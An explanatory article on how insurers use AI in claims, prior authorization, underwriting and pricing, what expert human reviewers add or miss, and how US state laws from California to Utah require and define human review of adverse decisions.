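# Expert human review of AI decisions in insurance: where it is required, how to design it and how to show that it works

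## How insurers decide, and where AI and experts come in

In expert human review of AI decisions in insurance, a qualified person checks, or makes, a decision that software has helped to prepare. Insurers decide whom to cover, at what price, and which claims and treatments to pay for. Four groups of subject-matter experts have traditionally done this work. Underwriters choose which applicants to accept and on what terms, actuaries work out what the cover should cost, claims adjusters investigate losses and settle what the insurer owes, and clinicians (nurses, pharmacists and physicians) judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software now does part of the work of all four groups and completes some cases without any of them.

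An adverse decision is one that goes against the customer, such as a denial, a reduction, a delay, a refusal of cover or a higher price. Much of the dispute about AI in insurance is about who should make these decisions.

### A motor claim

Suppose a driver runs into another car at a junction and reports it through the insurer's app. A claims handler, or the app itself, collects the policy number, the time and place, photographs and the other driver's details. Someone then has to confirm, usually by looking up a record, that the policy was in force and covered this driver and this use of the car. But if the driver was delivering food at the time, an adjuster has to read the policy wording and decide whether an exclusion applies.

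The insurer next decides who will handle the claim. A claim for a scraped door with no dispute about fault can be fast-tracked, while an injury claim goes to an experienced adjuster. A model may do this sorting from the reported facts. US state regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) list the claims tasks where these regulators look for AI. The tasks include assignment and fast-tracking, image analysis, fraud detection, ordering reports, and setting reserves, the sums an insurer puts aside for what a claim will probably cost.

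The next step is to estimate the size of the loss. Image software can estimate a repair cost from the photographs and the record of past repairs. The adjuster accepts the estimate or sends an appraiser to look at the car, because photographs can miss damage such as a bent frame behind the bumper. To decide who was at fault, the adjuster relies on the two drivers' statements, any police report and the local traffic rules. If something looks wrong, the file goes to a fraud investigator.

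The adjuster then offers a settlement or denies the claim. A large payment usually needs a manager's approval. A driver who disagrees can complain to the insurer, go to the regulator or sue. After paying, the insurer may try to recover the money from the other driver's insurer.

A person signs off at the end of this sequence, but by then software may have picked the adjuster, priced the repair and set the reserve, so the adjuster is judging a file partly produced by models.

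### A request for prior authorization

Health insurers make many of their most contested decisions before treatment. In utilization review, they check whether a treatment is medically necessary and covered. When this review happens before treatment, it is called prior authorization. Insurers defend prior authorization as a way to hold down costs and avoid unnecessary services. Many doctors think it has gone too far. In an American Medical Association survey cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*, 93% of doctors said that it delayed necessary care. Doctors are a party to this dispute, so the figure is better evidence of their experience than of how often insurers were wrong.

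When a physician wants to admit a stroke patient for inpatient rehabilitation, for example, the insurer's rules determine whether the admission needs authorization. If it does, the physician's office sends a request with the patient's medical records. Intake staff or software extract the patient's details, match them to a member and check that the records are complete. A nurse then compares the records with written clinical criteria. If the request meets the criteria, the insurer approves it. If not, the file normally goes to a physician working for the insurer, who may ask for more records or speak to the treating physician before approving, reducing or denying the request. The patient or the treating physician can appeal, first to the insurer and in many cases then to an outside reviewer.

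AI has entered these steps unevenly. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, analyses answers that 93 US health insurers gave to 16 states. Of the 76 that sold individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of those had it in production. For denial, 9 were using, planning or exploring it, and 4 of those had it in production. The executive summary's statement that 12% of companies use AI to deny requests overstates its use, because the 12% includes all nine insurers, five of which were still doing research.

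Several insurers described the asymmetry. One had built a model that could approve a request automatically or pass it to a person, but never deny it. Another used a tool that pulls relevant passages out of scanned records, and clinicians still had to review and edit the output. These are the insurers' own accounts, and the survey's counts are also uncertain. A separate question in the same survey produced a count of 18 companies with any AI in production for prior authorization, which is inconsistent with 29 in the individual market alone.

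Few patients reach the appeal step. Carroll (2025), in slides for the American Medical Association, cites figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, on Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public programme for older people. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed fewer than one denial in ten. The success rate does not show how many unappealed denials were wrong, because people probably appeal their stronger cases and often add documents when they do. The figures also do not separate out denials in which AI played a part. Still, because so few denials are appealed, it is hard to treat appeals as a sufficient safeguard against bad first decisions.

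### Underwriting, pricing and fraud checks

An underwriter starts from an application and other information the insurer can gather, such as medical records, driving history, an inspection or aerial photographs of a roof. The underwriter then accepts the application, refuses it or accepts it on worse terms. According to the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a background page updated in April 2026, life insurers reported using AI to approve or deny applications, assign applicants to risk classes and issue policies faster. NAIC minutes record that Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators in August 2026 that companies typically say they do not use AI for underwriting, or that they monitor it if they do. He also said that AI in underwriting is usually used to turn unstructured documents into structured data. These accounts are hard to reconcile,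 though some of the difference may come from what each company is willing to call AI.

Pricing differs from the other decisions because nobody normally looks at the individual case. Actuaries use their judgment earlier, when they estimate how much each characteristic adds to expected losses and build a set of rating factors. Software then applies the factors to every customer who asks for a quote. Motor and home insurers told the NAIC that they use machine learning for risk scoring and for setting the factors. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) found that none of the health insurers surveyed had put an AI model into production to calculate rating factors.

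Insurers check for fraud while they handle claims. A model looks for odd patterns, such as duplicate bills or a clinic that charges for visits that never happened, and an investigator decides whether the suspicion is justified. Humphreys reports that in the individual health market, 38 companies were using, planning or exploring AI to detect suspect claims and refer them for investigation. For AI that decides a claim automatically, with no person involved, once it finds no sign of fraud, the number was 29.

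### Predictive models, generative models and agents

The systems in these examples differ in what they produce. In the same August talk, Imsirovic offered regulators working definitions that fit insurance well.

Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag cases. Examples include models that sort motor claims into fast and slow tracks and models that set prices. The output is usually a number or a label that enters a defined process. An insurer can test it against what later happened, for instance by checking whether claims marked as simple stayed simple.

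Generative AI creates new content. It summarizes documents, drafts letters and extracts details from free text. An adjuster might receive a one-page summary of a 200-page injury file. Imsirovic warned that such output can sound confident when it is wrong. A summary can also leave out an important page, and an adjuster who reads only the summary cannot tell.

Agentic AI takes a series of steps toward a goal and can use tools, look things up, update a system or move a case forward. An insurer might let an agent process endorsements, which are changes to an existing policy, such as adding a driver. A more ambitious use would be to have an agent route and pay claims. One error by an agent can set off others before a person can step in, which is why Imsirovic asked whether the insurer can stop or reverse an action. He described most agentic systems in insurance as early pilots and said deployments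 were mainly in low-stakes roles, such as research assistance or answering common questions.

How much is at stake depends on the decision, not on which of these labels fits the system. A predictive score that leads to a refused life policy matters more to the customer than an AI agent that corrects an address. Imsirovic likewise told the working group that governance should be stricter for more important decisions and for systems that can do more alone, whatever the technology.

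### In the loop, on the loop and straight through

A human is in the loop when a person must act before an AI output takes effect, such as a physician who has to sign a denial. A human is on the loop when the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when a supervisor watches an AI agent process endorsements and can halt it. Straight-through processing means completing a case without anyone handling it, as when software approves a prior authorization request in seconds.

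An insurer can combine on-the-loop monitoring with straight-through processing. For example, a supervisor may watch approval rates across thousands of requests while no one opens the individual files. An insurer can also use different arrangements within one system, approving requests straight through but putting a person in the loop for every denial. Because one answer for the whole system can mislead, reviewers should ask whether a human is in the loop for each outcome.

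US regulators use related terms. In the NAIC papers, automation means that no human intervenes, augmentation means that the system suggests an answer to a person who decides, and support means that the system gives the person information without suggesting a decision.

DeFrain and colleagues asked health insurers how their algorithms divided among these categories. In 54 of the 84 answers, the automated share was zero; in 21 it was 5%, and in two it was 75%. These are shares of algorithms, so they don't show how many decisions are automated. A company with twenty algorithms, one of them automated, would answer 5% even if that one handled most of its cases. One respondent complained about this, asking whether to answer "By count of decisions or by impact of decisions?"

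Imsirovic told regulators that when he asks insurers about governance, the most consistent answer he gets is that "a human is in the loop". He mostly hears this in conversation and has not seen much documentation.

### Why insurance has its own regulators

Insurance customers pay now for a promise of payment if they suffer a loss later. The contract is long, and its definitions and exclusions are hard to read. Most customers find out what it covers when they claim, which may be years after the sale, and by then no other insurer will cover a loss that has already happened. Customers may never learn that an insurer's decision was poor.

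Insurers also routinely sort people by risk, so the law must define which differences in treatment are acceptable. Rules against unfair discrimination and rules on claims handling long predate AI, and they apply whether a person or an AI model makes the decision. The NAIC reminded insurers of this in a December 2023 model bulletin. Some laws also require a person to take part in certain decisions.

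In the United States, the states regulate insurers. They coordinate through the NAIC, a standard-setting organisation governed by the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories (NAIC, 2025). Its model laws and bulletins bind insurers only where a state adopts them. Twelve states have been piloting the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questions for examiners.

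In the European Union, national supervisors oversee insurers and coordinate through the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). In August 2025, EIOPA sent those supervisors an opinion explaining how existing insurance law applies to AI systems (EIOPA, 2025). The opinion created no new requirements and excluded systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk or prohibited. The high-risk class includes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

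### How many insurers use AI

The US figures below come from the NAIC, which has surveyed US insurers one line of business at a time. The European figures come from *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), a law firm's summary of EIOPA's survey of European insurers on generative AI.

| Insurers | Responses | Published | Share | What the share counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
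| US private motor | 193 | December 2022 | 88% | Use, plans and exploring |
| US home | 194 | August 2023 | 70% | Use, plans and exploring |
| US life | 161 | December 2023 | 58% | Use, plans and exploring |
| US health | 93 | May 2025 | 92% | Use, plans and exploring (84% use alone) |
| EU insurers, generative AI only | 347 | February 2026 | 65% | Use, including trials (a further 23% plan to within three years) |

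The US rows are not directly comparable. Humphreys points out that the motor and home surveys left out generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique that actuaries have used for decades, while the life and health surveys counted them. The wider definition may explain part of health's lead over motor. The gap between life and motor is, if anything, larger than it looks, because the figure for life insurers was lower even with these models included.

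The motor figure is also old. It comes from a survey that predates ChatGPT, reported in Gaffney (2022), *2021 Private Passenger Auto Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, so it does not show how motor insurers use generative AI in claims today. In that survey, 70% of the companies reported using AI in claims and only 2% in loss prevention, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2022). The health answers are more recent, from November 2024 to January 2025.

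EIOPA launched its survey in May 2025. When it announced the results, it said that most companies were still at the proof-of-concept stage (EIOPA, 2026), so the 65% includes many insurers that were testing the technology. Of the uses insurers reported, 64% were internal tools, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or assisting underwriters. The other 36% were customer-facing applications such as chatbots, and most of these were still trials.

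## What experts add to an AI decision, and what they get wrong

An insurer that says a human is in the loop assumes this person will notice when the AI is wrong and replace its output with something better. Experts are well placed to notice some errors that other people would miss. But they disagree with each other more than their managers expect, and in experiments, people advised by an AI system often do worse than the system alone.

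### Errors that need an expert

In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) had a language model recommend whether an insurer should cover small and medium-sized businesses, and recorded its mistakes. One restaurant claimed in its application that it served no liquor, but the attached menu listed a full bar with cocktails. The model missed the contradiction and recommended cover at the standard restaurant rate.

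An underwriter would care about the cocktails on the menu because a drunk customer may injure someone, who may then sue the restaurant. The underwriter would also see which facts are missing from the file, such as the bar's share of the restaurant's income, and ask for them before quoting. A lay checker who compared the recommendation with the application form would find that they matched. Even a checker who read the menu might not realise that the cocktails affect the price.

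Policy wording causes other mistakes, because an exclusion and its exceptions can be pages apart. For example, a home policy may exclude damage from water seeping for weeks but cover it if the leak was hidden inside a wall. Software that finds the exclusion but misses the exception will recommend a denial. A property adjuster knows that such exclusions often have exceptions, looks for one, and then finds out whether the owner could have seen the leak. A lay checker who looks up the exclusion will find it in the policy, word for word, and is likely to approve the denial. Underwriting guidelines can cause similar mistakes. In one of Roy and Singh's cases, a daycare on the premises should have triggered a special rule, but the software did not fully recognise this even after a second round of checking.

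A model can also be given a risk unlike anything in its training data. For example, a motor insurer might use a pricing model trained almost entirely on petrol cars to quote for electric ones, where minor battery damage can be very expensive to repair. An actuary would ask how many electric cars were in the data. A lay checker can confirm that the premium is within the normal range, but it will be if the model is treating the electric car as a petrol car. Roy and Singh gave their model 20 cases from lines of business new to it. Working alone, it expressed uncertainty and deferred to a person in only four.

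Plausible but false summaries are perhaps the hardest errors to spot. In the case of the stroke patient whose doctor wants inpatient rehabilitation, suppose the software's summary states that the patient walks without help. The therapist wrote those words about the patient's life before the stroke. A rehabilitation nurse or physician would notice that the statement doesn't fit the weakness described elsewhere in the records, and would check the therapist's note. A lay checker who searched the records for the phrase would find it and accept the summary.

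People without expertise can catch some of an AI's false statements. The output of Roy and Singh's model sometimes included a monitored alarm for a building when the submission mentioned none. Anyone with time to search the file could find this error, and so could a second piece of software. Experts matter most when the text of the file seems to support the AI's output and only someone who knows the work can tell that the output is wrong.

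### How far experts disagree with one another

In the mid-2010s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped an insurance company test whether its underwriters would judge the same case the same way. The company wrote realistic cases, and several dozen underwriters each set a premium for them. Claims adjusters did a similar exercise with identical claims. To compare any two people, the researchers divided the gap between their figures by the average of the two. Kahneman told Freakonomics that the company's executives expected a difference of about 10%.

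The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters, according to *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021), a review of *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter would quote $7,250 and another $12,750 for the same policy, and half of the underwriter pairs differed by more than that.

Kahneman gave other figures for the audit in a 2018 interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), putting the difference at 50% for underwriters and about 58% for adjusters. The adjusters' figure is therefore less certain, though every version is at least four times what the executives expected.

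These differences cost the insurer money. It loses customers when a quote is too high and loses money on claims when a quote is too low. It also overpays when an adjuster offers too much and risks a lawsuit when the offer is too low. Kahneman recalled that the company put the cost at probably over a billion dollars a year, while the book cites a senior executive's estimate of hundreds of millions for underwriting. Both figures are insiders' estimates of a cost that is hard to measure.

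Kahneman calls this scatter noise and distinguishes it from bias, which is the average error of a group's judgments. In the usual statistical measure of error, the two add up:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Averaging several independent judgments reduces noise but not bias. With n people, the noise falls by a factor of √n, so four opinions halve it. Twelve underwriters assessing the same risk would cut it to about 29% of its original size, though Kahneman said in the 2018 interview that they would eliminate it. But no insurer will put twelve underwriters on an ordinary policy, and a single reviewer who checks the AI's price isn't averaging anything. If the reviewer replaces that price, the customer's new price contains the reviewer's own noise.

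The audit measured how much underwriters disagreed but had no correct price to compare their answers with, so it does not show how far off each one was. It also asked for a judgment on an open scale. Experts agree far more when they apply written rules to stated facts. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of generated claims for testing AI, four claims experts in two pairs worked through about a tenth of the case families without seeing the answers. The two experts in each pair agreed about 91% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 for one pair and 0.81 for the other. The experts matched the reference answer on 94% of individual judgments and 96% of payout amounts. The facts in real claims are rarely this clear, so adjusters at work probably agree less often.

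Replacing people with software does not necessarily remove the noise. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argued that a machine gives the same judgments as long as its algorithm stays the same, although it may introduce bias. That is true of a pricing formula, but language models are less consistent. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) tested 13 leading models on underwriting conversations that domain experts helped to design. Performance fell by up to 20% when a model had to succeed at the same task in repeated runs. The models also made up facts even though they had tools for looking them up.

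### What happens when people and AI work together

An inconsistent expert could still improve decisions by catching the AI's worst errors. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside insurance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared these using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

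People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). An insurer can therefore truthfully report that AI has made its staff more accurate, even if the AI would have been more accurate without them.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface and an AI system with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize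 that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This fits the insurance examples, where an underwriter has to know why alcohol matters to find the menu suspicious.

The kind of task also mattered, and combinations lost accuracy when participants chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive but not significantly different from zero. Most expert review in insurance means choosing among fixed options, such as approving or denying a treatment. Showing participants the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

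Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's generative models, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI without people, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

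Combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, a link the 2024 analysis had not found. Both results are exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. More importantly for insurers, results varied widely between experiments, and the participants in this research have ranged from doctors to students and paid online workers, so a pooled average is weak evidence about a particular underwriting team. In the bird and hotel tasks, the person and the AI also had much the same information, whereas an adjuster can telephone a witness or send someone to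 look at the car.

### An underwriting test with a software critic

Roy and Singh's experiment is much closer to an underwriter's daily work. The task was to underwrite commercial property and casualty insurance, which covers a business against damage to its property and claims by other people. The experiment used 500 cases (100 simple, 250 medium and 150 complex) from a collection of underwriting conversations made by the data company Snorkel AI.

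The system used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two roles. In the first, it read the submission and the insurer's guidelines, listed the risk factors, and recommended covering the business, declining it or referring it to a person. In the second, as a critic, it checked every stated fact against the submission, looked for breaches of the guidelines and tried at least one hypothetical scenario. The model then returned to its first role, revised its recommendation once and passed it to an underwriter. The system could not issue a policy itself.

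One case concerned a 15-unit apartment building from 1970 with few past losses. The first draft recommended cover with a discount. The critic pointed out that an inspection had found the building still had its original wiring, and cited the guideline on electrical systems in buildings from before 1980. The revised recommendation kept the discount but required the owner to update the wiring within a year. An underwriter independently came to the same answer.

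The study treated decisions that experienced underwriters had agreed on as the correct answers, with a senior reviewer settling disagreements. Roy and Singh ran the tests in November and December 2025.

| Measure | Model alone | Model with critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct recommendation, all 500 cases | 92% | 96% |
| Correct recommendation, simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| Correct recommendation, medium cases | 93% | 97% |
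| Correct recommendation, complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with an invented or unsupported claim | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky cases wrongly recommended for cover | 18 | 5 |
| Cases missing a key risk factor | 35% | 12% |
| Planted contradictions noticed, out of 30 | 13 | 27 |

The critic helped most with complex cases and hardly at all with simple ones. About one in eight of its warnings was a false alarm. Using the critic added about five minutes per case and raised the cost of running the model from $0.29 to $0.55.

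The most useful number for designing a review may be the 12% of cases that were still missing a key risk factor, because a recommendation can be right even when its reasons are incomplete.

The study cannot show whether underwriters are more accurate than the software, because it used underwriters' decisions as the correct answers, which makes their accuracy 100% by definition. Roy and Singh also give a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases, which is hard to reconcile with that definition. The correct answers came from a panel's consensus, which hides the kind of disagreement that Kahneman found, and an underwriter working alone would not match the panel every time.

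The study also does not report how accurate the underwriters were after they had read the AI's recommendation; the 96% is the software's accuracy. Underwriters took about 120 minutes to do a case by hand and 5 to 10 minutes to review one the AI had prepared. It would be valuable to know how often they found a missing risk factor during these reviews.

Roy and Singh describe the results as upper bounds. The study used selected, cleaned cases and one insurer's guidelines, and nobody tracked which policies led to losses. The results also come from a single model, and newer ones may do better.

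### Other tests against insurance professionals

Language models can do well on standardized actuarial questions without being reliable at professional work. *INS-ActBench* (2026) found this when it compared nine models with people who had actuarial training, using 12,050 test items made from the exam materials of 16 actuarial associations. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025) supports this with results from a Chinese test of 14,430 insurance questions. The models in that test were weakest in actuarial skills, in writing promotional text that complies with the rules, and in reasoning about decisions.

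Professionals do not always outperform AI. Liability insurers pay lawyers to defend their customers, and they need to check the lawyers' bills. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), the two best language models scored 0.92 at deciding whether to approve or dispute a legal invoice, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. Experienced lawyers, the best human group, scored 0.72. The test covered only legal billing, and its answer key is open to argument because the reviewers often gave different reasons for disputing a charge. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a senior professional will be good at every checking task, since comparing hundreds of charges with a list of billing rules takes patience more than legal judgment.

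These tests compare models with professionals or with an answer key. They do not measure how well an insurance expert and an AI system perform together, which is what an insurer most needs to know.

### When an expert adds accuracy

A reviewer corrects some of the AI's errors and spoils some of its correct outputs. Let a be the share of outputs that the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. Then:

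accuracy after review = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review helps only if (1 − a)c is larger than aw, where a is the software's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. With the 96% accuracy that Roy and Singh report, 1,000 recommendations would contain 40 errors. A reviewer who corrects half of them fixes 20 cases, so decisions get worse overall if the same reviewer wrongly changes more than 20 of the 960 correct recommendations, or about 2%. For complex cases, where the software was right 93% of the time, the limit is almost 4%. For simple cases, it is about 0.5%.

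This treats all errors as equally bad. Some errors are worse than others, and the choice of which cases to route to an expert should take that into account. But it does explain why a good underwriter can improve decisions on difficult accounts and still make decisions on routine renewals worse.

An expert is most likely to add accuracy on the kinds of cases he or she judges better than the AI does. An insurer has to test this on its own files, since job titles and general benchmarks are poor guides. An expert who can get information the AI lacks, by examining a patient or inspecting a roof, also has an advantage that a better model would not remove. The 2026 meta-analysis gives some support for dividing the work, so that software might estimate the repair cost while the adjuster decides who was at fault.

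The expert also needs clear standards, because two reviewers who understand a guideline differently will correct the AI in opposite directions. Even a skilled reviewer will add little if they accept the AI's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, or if years of approving outputs have weakened their skill.

Agreement between the expert and the AI is weak evidence that these conditions hold. Kahneman told Freakonomics about a university where one reader graded an applicant's essay and passed it to a second reader with the grade on the front page. The staff used to write the grade on the back, but stopped because the two readers disagreed so often.

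### Accountability and the chance to be heard

Insurers and lawmakers may want a person to decide even where the person adds no accuracy, partly so that someone is accountable. A customer, a court or a regulator can ask a physician why she denied a treatment, and she may face professional consequences if she has no good answer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In such cases, the right comparison is between people with AI and people without it, and people did better with AI.

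For a physician to be accountable for a decision, she must have read enough to explain it and must have been free to decide otherwise. If she signs hundreds of denials without opening the files, the insurer has a name to put on each letter but nobody who can explain the decision, however accurate the AI system is.

The other reason is that customers may want to tell someone what happened and have that person take it into account. A homeowner might report a burst pipe three weeks late because she was in hospital. Even an expert reviewer gives her no hearing if they only reread her file. She needs to reach someone who will listen and has the power to change the decision. Hearing her may also make the decision more accurate, since she knows a fact missing from the file. But many people would say she deserves a hearing even if the answer stays the same.

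Hearings make decisions less consistent. Kahneman argued in the same interview that fairness requires treating people in the same situation identically. His interviewer, the economist Steve Levitt, was less troubled by random variation as long as it was unbiased, and compared it to a shop that rounds a customer's change up or down at random. Kahneman replied that a regular customer of such a shop plays the game many times. Insurance customers usually make too few claims for their luck with adjusters to even out.

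An insurer can reduce this problem without refusing to listen. It could let a reviewer depart from the AI's recommendation after a hearing only if the reviewer records a new fact or a specific error in the file. The homeowner's hospital stay would then count whichever adjuster took her call.

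## Where US law requires a person to decide

US requirements for a person to make insurance decisions come from state statutes, nearly all of them about health insurance, and from federal rules for Medicare, rather than from a single law. Most of the state laws are new. California's took effect in January 2025, four more states passed laws that year, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws.

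These laws differ on who may carry out the required review, so a process that complies with one state's law can break another's. Indiana lets any employee do it. From January 2027, Iowa will often require a physician in the same specialty as the doctor who requested the treatment, or a similar one. Journalists tend to report only that AI cannot deny care on its own, which is not enough detail for designing a review.

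A compliance team can compare the statutes by which decisions each one covers, when a person must act, what qualification that person needs, whether the person must exercise independent judgment, and what the insurer must disclose or record.

### Which decisions the law covers

Each of these laws covers some decisions that go against the patient or the doctor, but they differ in which ones. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires human approval for denials. California's SB 1120, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), also bars software from delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.

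The Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026) covers denials, delays and downgrades. A downgrade can mean replacing the requested service with a lower-level one or moving an urgent request onto the standard timetable. Many insurers would regard the second change as routine sorting, but it might add several days to the wait of a patient in a hospital bed.

Insurers can also downcode a claim after treatment, which means changing the billing code a doctor submitted, or the payment for it, so that the doctor receives less. The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) does not allow an automated tool to be the sole basis for downcoding a claim on medical necessity unless someone has reviewed the patient's medical record. Illinois has passed a broader rule that takes effect in 2028. According to Becker's, it lets software flag a claim but requires a person to make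 or review every downcoding decision.

So an insurer needs a list of everything its software does with a request, including steps that may not look like decisions. For example, a model that triggers a request to the doctor for more records may delay care.

### When the person must act

Iowa allows AI to do the initial review of a request but not to be the "sole basis" for a decision to deny, delay or downgrade it. Under this wording alone, a reviewer who adds one sentence to the software's reasoning could claim that the software was no longer the sole basis.

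An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's bill, *S. B. 444*, similarly would have barred software from being the sole basis of an adverse determination. The version that passed, *Senate Bill 444* (2026), instead bars software from issuing an adverse determination to a patient until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer takes part. Compliance with this rule is easier to check, since an examiner can compare the time of the review with the time of the letter.

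California requires a person to be involved even earlier in the process. A licensed professional must decide medical necessity by considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A physician who signs after reading only an AI summary would have trouble showing that she considered all of these.

The California law is less clear about approvals. One sentence prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care. The next allows only a licensed professional to make "a determination of medical necessity", which, read literally, includes approving care. But that sentence refers to an older paragraph that restricts only who may deny or modify a request. Another paragraph lets ordinary health plan staff approve requests. The better reading is probably that software may still approve them too. The California Department of Insurance's *Use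 of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both rules without settling the question. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) called the statute "both prescriptive and vague".

In Washington, a health plan's software may handle and approve requests for prior authorization, subject to some conditions. If the plan wants to refuse a request as not medically necessary, a licensed provider has to review it first, according to the sponsor's statement in *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (Washington Senate Democrats, 2026).

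### What qualification the person needs

Indiana's rule on downcoding requires only that the person be "an employee or contractor of the insurer". A claims clerk could therefore qualify, even though the question is whether the treatment was medically necessary.

California and Colorado require a licensed or regulated professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues in the request. A licence alone is therefore not enough. For example, a dermatologist is a licensed physician but may not be competent to judge whether a stroke patient needs inpatient rehabilitation.

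In Iowa, the qualifications a reviewer needs depend on who made the request. If a physician made it, only a physician may deny or downgrade it, and that physician must practise in the same or a similar specialty and be trained to treat the patient's condition. If another kind of professional made it, the reviewer must be a clinical peer with experience of the condition or the service. The software that assigns files therefore needs data on the requester's profession and specialty to pick a reviewer.

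The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires the person who makes an adverse decision to know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. The paragraph that sets this test doesn't mention a licence. But when a physician appeals, the reviewer must be a licensed physician, or a pharmacist if the dispute is about a drug.

### Whether the judgment must be independent

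Utah's law is the most explicit on this point. The person who denies a request must exercise "independent medical judgment" and must not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The statute doesn't name AI there, but National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) interprets "any other source" to include it. The bill's sponsor wrote in Deseret News (2026) that denials must not rest on "automated screening or unchecked recommendations".

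Reviewers who consult a specialist because they don't know the condition are exempt from the duty of independent judgment. The exemption makes sense, since someone who needs a specialist's advice cannot judge the case alone. But these reviewers still may not rely solely on another source, which seems to include the specialist. They should probably record their own findings from the file as well as the specialist's advice.

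Other states protect the reviewer's judgment less directly. Georgia bars software from superseding the clinical peer's judgment, and California bars it from supplanting decisions by health care providers. Both rules help a physician who disagrees with the software, but they do less to prevent a physician from agreeing with it every time without opening the file.

### What the insurer must disclose or record

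Colorado asks for the most detail about the process. Insurers must tell state agencies which utilization review tasks they use AI for and at what points, what qualifications the reviewers have, and whether a person must approve an adverse decision. The AI system must also produce and retain audit logs and other records that show compliance.

In Iowa, the doctor who made the request must receive written reasons signed by the person who denied it, along with an attestation of that person's specialty, board certifications and education. The law doesn't require the insurer to disclose that it used AI. In California, denial letters must give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the denial, which makes it hard for an insurer to conceal that the named professional didn't review the request.

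In Washington, the patient and the doctor learn the reviewer's credentials after a denial, as National Law Review explains. Insurers must also report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials AI aided. An insurer therefore has to define "aided" and record whether it applies to each denial at the time. If the AI only summarised the records, one insurer might count the denial and another might not, so their percentages would not be comparable.

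| Law | Decisions covered | When a person must act | Who must act | Independent judgment | Disclosure and records | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 1120 | Denial, delay, modification | Makes the medical-necessity decision | Licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | Software may not supplant providers' decisions | Policies filed with the regulator and open to the public on request; software open to audit | January 1, 2025 |
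| Georgia SB 444 | Adverse determination | Before software issues it to the patient | Qualified review agent or entity, with a clinical peer taking part | Software may not supersede the peer's judgment | No explicit AI disclosure | January 1, 2027 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Denial, delay, downgrade | Decides denials and downgrades; AI may not be the sole basis for a delay | Physician in a similar specialty, or a clinical peer | Not stated | Signed reasons and attestation to the requesting provider | AI rule July 1, 2026; reviewer rules January 1, 2027 |
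| Utah SB 319 | Adverse preauthorization decision | Makes the decision | Person who knows the condition or consults a specialist | Required, except where a specialist is consulted | AI use disclosed to the state, network providers, patients and the public | January 1, 2027 |
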